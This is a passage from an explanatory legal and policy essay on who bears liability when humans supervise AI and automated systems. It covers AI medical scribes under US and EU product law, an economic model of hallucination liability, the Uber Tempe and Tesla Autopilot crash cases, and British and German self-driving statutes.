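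American product liability law distinguishes defects in manufacture, design and warnings, though courts disagree about when software is a product. Suppose an AI scribe often omits symptoms that patients mention in passing. The warnings may be defective if the maker didn't tell doctors about this. The design may also be defective if the maker could reasonably have reduced the omissions, for example by highlighting the parts of the conversation that the summary left out.

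A warning doesn't always excuse a design that the maker could have made safer. The common instruction to review every output may not excuse the maker, because supervisors predictably miss errors when errors are rare. A maker's advertising may also contradict its warning. If it advertises a saving of three minutes per patient and a proper check takes four, a court can ask how the buyer was supposed to do the check and still save the time.

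Makers must also consider foreseeable misuse. After the FDA's 2022 letter, a company that sells stroke software could hardly claim surprise if a team treated a missing alert as proof that the arteries are clear. The company could add a message that a physician must still read the scan. If the hospital then switched the message off, it would bear much more of the fault.

### The new European product rules

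The EU has revised its Product Liability Directive to cover software, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the old directive still governs earlier ones. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account how the maker presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, and its ability to learn or gain new features after sale. The maker also remains responsible for updates within its control, so it can't defend itself by arguing that the scribe was safe when the hospital bought it if a later update caused the harm or if the maker failed to supply an update needed for safety.

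Defects in opaque software are hard to prove, so the directive eases the claimant's burden of proof. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the maker doesn't comply. The court must also presume a defect if the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules intended to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can rebut each presumption.

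The directive also prevents a maker from avoiding liability to the patient by blaming the supervisor. If a defective tool and a doctor's careless check together injure him, he can recover his full loss from the maker, which can then seek a share from the doctor or hospital under national law. But the directive covers only death, injury, and certain damage to property and data, so it would not help the father whose benefits Ruth stopped, or a driver who lost his Uber account.

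A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped people who had to prove fault, but the European Commission has withdrawn the proposal. The economists De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, describe the lost rule as a presumption of fault for AI operators. Its main presumption was narrower. Once a claimant had established fault, the court would presume that the fault had caused what the AI did. The proposal was also not meant for cases in which AI only advised a person who then made the decision. Its withdrawal may therefore matter less for supervised tools than it seems.

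Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation such as a hospital takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. It must then manage the risks, prepare technical documentation and have the system assessed. The original provider must normally help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out any change into a high-risk system.

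These duties will start with the Act's other high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest. They suit a deliberate change better than a gradual one. A hospital that issues a policy to use its scribe for emergency triage has probably changed the tool's purpose. This is much less clear if the night nurses gradually start checking the summaries to see who looks urgent. Article 25 also doesn't provide for compensation, although a breach of these duties could support a patient's claim.

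### One missed heart attack and three kinds of creep

Suppose that in late 2028 a man tells a nurse at an emergency department in an EU country that his chest hurts when he climbs stairs. The hospital bought an AI scribe in 2027 to write down such conversations. The man then has a heart attack that prompt treatment would have prevented. Who could be liable depends on how the scribe came to influence his care.

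Suppose the maker had released an update that suggests diagnoses, the scribe had proposed "muscular pain", and the doctor had accepted this and sent the patient home. The maker would be the most exposed to liability because it controlled the update. If the feature made the scribe a medical device and the maker had skipped the required assessment, the patient could also ask the court to presume a defect. The doctor might be negligent for ignoring symptoms she could have asked about, which would make the hospital vicariously liable as her employer. The hospital might also be negligent itself if nobody had reviewed the update.

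Now suppose the software is unchanged, but managers have started sorting waiting patients by its summaries. The man's summary left out the stairs, so he waited for five hours. The main claim would be against the hospital, because it used a transcription tool for emergency triage without testing it for that. This is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so Article 25 probably applies. The hospital might also count as a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive if it substantially modified the product, though a new use alone is probably not enough. The nurse who followed the managers' procedure is unlikely to be liable unless the danger was obvious. The maker can argue that it never intended this use, but that argument is not very convincing if its sales staff had recommended it.

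In the last version, neither the maker nor the managers changed anything. The doctor had gradually stopped questioning patients herself and relied on the summary, which omitted the stairs. She may be liable because she could have asked the patient about them. The hospital is vicariously liable for her negligence, and also directly liable if it gave her no time to ask. The maker may still be liable if the omission is a defect, because reliance on a summary is foreseeable.

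| What changed | Doctor or nurse | Hospital | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker added diagnoses | Exposed if she accepted the suggestion carelessly | Exposed through her, and for ignoring the update | Most exposed |
| The hospital used summaries for triage | Little exposed if she followed procedure | Most exposed, and may take on the provider's duties | Exposed if it encouraged or should have expected this use |
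| The doctor stopped asking questions | Exposed | Exposed through her, and for an impossible caseload | Exposed if the summary was defective |

In England the man would probably sue the NHS trust in all three versions. The trust owes him a non-delegable duty and is vicariously liable for its employees, whereas he would have to prove negligence to succeed against the maker of pure software.

### Contracts and insurance

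The defendant who pays the patient may not bear the final loss. According to Clyde & Co, an English hospital can seek to recover money from a developer under an indemnity (a contractual promise to cover certain losses) or by claiming a contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. A contribution claim works only if the developer is liable to the patient for the same damage, so a hospital without an indemnity faces the same problems of proof as the patient.

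Software contracts often shift the loss to the customer. They may require the customer to verify every output and indemnify the maker, and they may limit the maker's liability to the past year's fees. Suppose a clinic pays £6,000 a year for an AI scribe and has to pay a patient £100,000. Under such a limit, the clinic can recover at most £6,000 from the maker and must bear at least £94,000 itself. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small clinic usually accepts the standard ones.

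These terms don't bind the patient, who never agreed to them. Under the revised EU directive, the maker also can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. The terms matter most when the patient sues the clinic instead of the maker, or when the maker asks the clinic to reimburse it.

The clinic may then turn to its insurer. Clyde & Co warn of "silent AI", meaning policies that neither clearly cover nor clearly exclude losses from AI-assisted decisions. Some insurers are resolving this doubt by excluding such losses. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A clinic could have a contract that makes it responsible for checking the tool and a policy that won't pay if the check misses an error. Professional liability cover is usually separate, so the clinic would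 have to read both policies.

Some makers accept more of the risk. De Chiara and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which promised in 2023 to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI's output. They suggest that such a promise can encourage people to use a product and commit its maker to improving it.

### An economic model of who should pay

De Chiara and colleagues also ask who *should* be liable when an expert follows a hallucination and injures a third party. In their model, a doctor chooses between a safe treatment, worth 0 to her, and a risky one. In their example, the risky treatment is worth 4 to her but has a 30% chance of going wrong, in which case the patient loses 20 and she loses 4 in reputation. The expected loss of 0.3 × 24 = 7.2 is greater than the benefit of 4, so without further information the safe treatment is better for society.

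The doctor can buy an AI tool that recommends one of the treatments. The recommendation is always right when the tool is reliable and right half the time when it hallucinates, so a tool that is reliable 60% of the time is right 80% of the time. Checking the recommendation costs the doctor 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations.

If this tool recommends the risky treatment, the model's formulas give the doctor the following expected payoffs:

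| Who pays for the patient's harm | Doctor doesn't check | Doctor checks |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 1.68 | 2.30 |
| The maker | 3.61 | 2.69 |

If the doctor has to pay for harm, she checks the tool's output, which is also best for society because she bears all the harm. If the maker pays, she follows the tool without checking, although a doctor with more reputation to lose might still check, or even check too much.

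Making the doctor liable removes the maker's reason to improve the tool. In the model, buyers can't see how much the maker has invested in accuracy, so it can't charge more for a better product. If the maker is liable, each additional percentage point of reliability saves it 0.03 in expected compensation when nobody checks, but only 0.006 when the doctor checks, because she catches most of the hallucinations. A more skilful supervisor can therefore lead the maker to build a less accurate tool.

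De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability can be better than developer liability only if it induces the operator to check and the checking is worth its cost. With the values they use, a liable doctor checks if the tool's reliability is between about 14% and 89%. Below that range she ignores the tool, and above it she relies on it without checking. Near the top of the range, developer liability is better even though a liable doctor would still check, because the gain from a more accurate tool outweighs the loss of her checks. The best rule may therefore change as the technology improves.

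They also consider making the maker liable only if the doctor has checked the tool's output. This encourages checking, but the doctor must be able to prove in court that she did it. Because the rule rewards proof of checking, it can also produce nominal supervision. If nobody can verify what she found and she has little reputation to lose, she may discover a hallucination and follow the tool anyway, because her check has moved the liability to the maker.

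The model is theoretical, so it is not evidence of how real doctors or companies respond to liability. Its result depends on buyers being unable to see how much the maker invests. If they could see this, operator liability would lead to the right amount of both checking and investment. The model also assumes that the operator can pay for all the harm, which a small uninsured clinic may be unable to do.

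The model's most important limit for nominal supervision is that it treats the doctor as both supervisor and operator. In a hospital, managers determine how much time a check takes away from other patients. With the illustrative values, checking is no longer worthwhile at any level of reliability if its cost rises about sevenfold, from 0.2 to more than 1.42. A liable doctor with an impossible caseload would then stop checking, and the rationale for making her liable in the model would disappear. Making the hospital liable could still improve supervision, because the hospital can reduce the caseload.

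## Supervising a self-driving car

Driving has produced more law about supervising automation than medicine has, partly because a car's data often show what the machine and the person were doing during a crash. American prosecutors have charged people who were supposed to be watching an automated car, and a jury has divided the fault for a death between a driver and a carmaker. Britain and Germany have passed statutes on who is legally responsible when a car drives itself.

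### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car was driving itself toward her at about 45 mph, with Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat to supervise it. The car hit and killed Herzberg.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

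- 5.6 seconds before impact, the radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle.
- Over the next few seconds, the classification switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". With each switch the software discarded her earlier positions, so it never worked out that she was crossing the road.
- At 1.5 seconds, the software detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it.
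- At 1.2 seconds, it predicted a collision that it could no longer steer around. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking, in case the alarm was false. The car gave Vasquez no alert during this delay.
- At 0.2 seconds, an alarm sounded and the car began a plan to slow down gently. Its permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften one.
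- At 0.02 seconds, Vasquez turned the wheel. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with that braking on, varying how Herzberg walked. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo assumed in these simulations that the sensors worked perfectly.

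Vasquez was therefore the last safeguard, and the car alerted her a fifth of a second before impact. The NTSB found that nothing blocked her view, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds.

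Unlike Ruth at the benefits agency, Vasquez could see what she needed to and had the power to stop the car. But people do this kind of job badly. She had already completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", meaning poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails.

Uber had also made the job harder. When Vasquez started training, each car carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 Uber gave both tasks to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. A second operator might have spotted Herzberg, or at least objected to the television show. Uber filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine. It therefore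 had reason to know that the problem went beyond one careless employee.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. These findings don't rank blame, because the NTSB doesn't assign it, and federal law keeps the agency's reports out of civil claims for damages.

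### Why prosecutors charged only the operator

The Maricopa County prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain why. With Uber no longer a potential defendant, there was no conflict, so her office returned the case to Maricopa County. Prosecutors there charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal.

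One possible reason is that Uber employees other than the operator were unlikely to have committed a crime, which was Morgan's view in *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?*. Stamp (2024) argues in *The Reckless Tolerance of Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Testing* that prosecutors should have charged Uber itself with negligent homicide. She points out that Arizona's courts and legislators have consistently supported criminal penalties for companies guilty of that offence.

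If Stamp is right about the law, Uber could have been prosecuted, but convicting it would probably have been harder than convicting Vasquez. Her failure was one person's behaviour on one evening, and a camera had recorded it. Uber's failure was several decisions, probably made by different people, and some had a reasonable purpose, such as avoiding sudden braking for false alarms. A prosecutor would have had to prove a gross departure from reasonable care. The 18 operators and the decision to remove the second person would have been useful evidence. Polk mentioned neither in her letter, which she wrote eight months before the NTSB adopted its report.

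In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes the hearing. Her lawyer said that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor said that she "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Uber had in fact added a recording task, although the tablet's data show that Vasquez wasn't doing that either. Her lawyers said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on another phone. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether that was true.

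The plea also did not settle how responsible she was for the death. Negligent homicide in Arizona requires proof that the defendant caused a death through criminal negligence, a grossly unreasonable failure to notice a serious risk. Endangerment requires proof that the defendant recklessly exposed someone to a substantial risk, but not that she caused a death.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Meyer, 2019), while Vasquez, who was supervising the car, was convicted. Htin calls her a "liability sponge", which is close to Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. The label describes the criminal outcome well, but it shouldn't imply that she was powerless. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone can be expected to respond instantly, but an attentive operator would have had a few seconds. It is more doubtful that people can stay attentive for hours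 while nothing happens; even so, they can choose not to stream a television show.

### From holding the lane to watching the road

Most drivers who supervise automation have a system designed to do less than Uber's. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and distance from the car in front, and lane-centring steers it between the lines. A car that does both has Level 2 automation on the industry's scale from 0 to 5, and its driver must still watch the road all the time. Holding a lane and a speed is a technical task, but watching the road involves judgement, because the driver has to notice that a child near the kerb matters and decide what to do.

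On a motorway, a Level 2 system may work for an hour without needing help. The driver sees the car slow down for traffic again and again, and gradually comes to rely on it to notice everything else. This is task creep through habit, as with the stroke software, and it can happen without any change to the car. The NTSB found that driver inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to two Tesla crashes, a fatal one in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and a second in Culver City, California, in 2018. The driver in Williston had used Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, for 37 minutes of his last trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

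The NTSB also says that product names such as Autopilot can add to public confusion about what the cars can do. For years, Tesla checked drivers' attention mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel, which shows where a driver's hands are but not where she is looking. In December 2023, after the federal regulator concluded that these checks might not prevent misuse, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States for a software update that strengthened them.

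Prosecutors have treated the person behind the wheel of such a car as its driver. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot left a motorway near Los Angeles, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. California charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter. According to NHPR, he was thought to be the first driver to face a felony charge over a crash with partial automation switched on. He pleaded no contest, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt, and received two years' probation in 2023.

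Vasquez was paid to watch the road, whereas Riad was an ordinary motorist using a feature sold to the public. Both got probation, and neither Uber nor Tesla faced criminal charges. Neither case went to trial, so they give little guidance on how far automation reduces a driver's guilt. Even at trial, a criminal court must find a defendant guilty or not guilty, whereas a civil jury can divide the fault.

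### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through the Florida Keys with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at more than 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was severely injured. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected both the stop sign and the parked car.

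Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, and in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the company 33% at fault and McGee 67%. The jury put the losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone, bringing the award against the company to $243 million.

The claim had two parts, defective design and inadequate warnings. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had:

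- a geofence, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road
- a camera to check that he was watching the road
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

A geofence restricts a driving feature to the roads it was designed for, so the supervisor doesn't have to enforce that limit. According to Tesla's manual, Autopilot's steering function was for motorways and similar roads, but drivers could use it elsewhere. In a clinic, the equivalent would be an AI scribe built not to suggest diagnoses, even when a doctor asks for them.

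The Chamber replies that these features were not standard in 2019, that no car on sale then would have prevented the crash, and that braking for objects beside the road could cause dangerous false stops. It also says that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. This last point is serious, because a car that ignores the accelerator can also be dangerous. It answers the claim about the camera less convincingly, because the camera might have warned McGee when he looked down. According to *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026), the plaintiffs argue on appeal that the evidence allowed the jury to find that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety.

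Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But a company can deserve punishment for its own conduct even if someone else was more at fault, so the jury's fault percentages alone don't settle whether punitive damages were justified.

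The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also backed Tesla, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese report based on the American site Electrek. They want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the $200 million punitive award to about $128 million if the court based it on Tesla's share of the compensation, but would not change the award if the court based it on the full $129 million.

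The appeal was still undecided on 9 November 2026, when Tesla was urging the court to throw out the verdict, according to Curley (2026) in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. Even if the verdict survives, other juries could divide fault differently. But this jury did not accept that a supervisor's carelessness relieves the maker of all responsibility.

### Britain's immunity for the user-in-charge

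Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles in advance who should be watching, a question people argued about after a crash in the American cases. A car can be authorised as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. Neither Uber's test car nor McGee's Tesla would qualify, because both depended on someone watching. The government must also set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers.

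While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". She is not criminally liable for how the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. But she must be licensed and fit to drive, so she can't be drunk. She also keeps duties other than driving, such as making sure that the car is insured and that children wear seat belts.

She must also take over if the car issues a "transition demand". The car has to give her enough time to prepare, keep driving safely in the meantime, and deal safely with the situation if she doesn't respond. Her immunity ends when that time runs out, so a user-in-charge who sleeps through the demand can commit an offence. She commits no offence if the car runs a red light while driving itself, even if she was looking out of the side window.

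An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the carmaker or software developer, is legally responsible for how the car drives. It must be of good repute and financially sound, and it must keep the car safe after sale. Regulators can fine it or suspend the car's authorisation. The company and its senior managers can commit a crime by withholding safety information or giving false information. But the Act doesn't make the company guilty of careless driving in the user's place, so a death might lead to fines and compensation without anyone being guilty of a driving offence.

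An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the injured person, who doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, which may be the maker.

The 2024 Act received royal assent in May 2024, but much of it depends on detailed regulations. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of self-driving passenger services from spring 2026. Until an authorised car is on the road, no private driver can use the immunity. The Act also restricts marketing that could make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* blamed Autopilot for this kind of confusion.

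### Germany's technical supervisor

Since 2021, German law has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas as long as a "technical supervisor" is available. The supervisor may work from a distant control room. If a broken-down lorry blocks the road, the vehicle can propose crossing a solid line to get past, and the supervisor approves or rejects the manoeuvre. She must also switch the system off when necessary, respond to fault signals and contact the passengers if the vehicle has stopped itself for safety.

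She doesn't have to watch the road continuously. The vehicle must detect when it has reached its limits and stop safely without her. Her main duty is therefore to answer specific requests, which people do much better than watching for rare failures. The company could still overload her by assigning her too many vehicles.

In Germany, the technical supervisor has no general immunity and could face a claim or a criminal charge if she carelessly approves a dangerous manoeuvre and someone dies. But the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, is liable for injuries even if nobody was careless, and must buy insurance that also covers the supervisor. An injured person has to prove that the supervisor was at fault, whereas the law presumes that an ordinary driver was at fault unless he proves otherwise.

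### Whether clinics and law firms could have the same rules

The British immunity applies only after a regulator has accepted that the car is safe without supervision, so it doesn't excuse poor supervision. Three other features make the immunity workable, and clinics and law firms mostly lack them or have weaker versions.

| Feature | Self-driving car in Britain | Clinic with an AI scribe | Law firm with an AI research tool |
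|---|---|---|---|
| Defined handover | A transition demand, with time to respond | None, because the doctor must check every note | None, because a lawyer must check every citation |
| Authorised entity | Answers for how the car drives | The maker may have certified itself | The regulator authorises the firm, but not the tool |
| Compulsory insurance | Pays without proof of carelessness | Usually pays only if the doctor or clinic is liable | Usually pays only if the firm is liable |

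The handover would be the hardest to copy, because a tool can request help only when it detects a problem. A scribe can mark a passage where the audio was unclear, but if it leaves out a mention of chest pain because it classified the remark as small talk, it won't alert the doctor. Uber's software similarly didn't recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

If a legislature gave doctors immunity without first making someone else pay, a patient could lose both her claim against the doctor and her vicarious liability claim against the clinic. People injured by self-driving cars in Britain don't face this problem, because the insurer must pay whether or not the user-in-charge did anything wrong.

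A narrow medical tool can come much closer to the British model. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. It refers patients with a positive result to a specialist and reports when a photograph is too poor to use, which works as a defined handover. Its maker has said it accepts liability for the software's performance and carries malpractice insurance. This was the company's own commitment, though, so a clinic relying on it would need to check the contract.

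Solicitors who supervise an authorised AI law firm in England do not get the immunity given to the person in charge of a self-driving car. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help clients recover small debts. The SRA said that the system would not propose case law, where the risk of invented citations is high, and that named solicitors would remain accountable for everything it produced. The founders planned to check every output at first and move to samples later. Once they do, most of the firm's letters will go out without a solicitor reading them, but the named solicitors will still be accountable for them.
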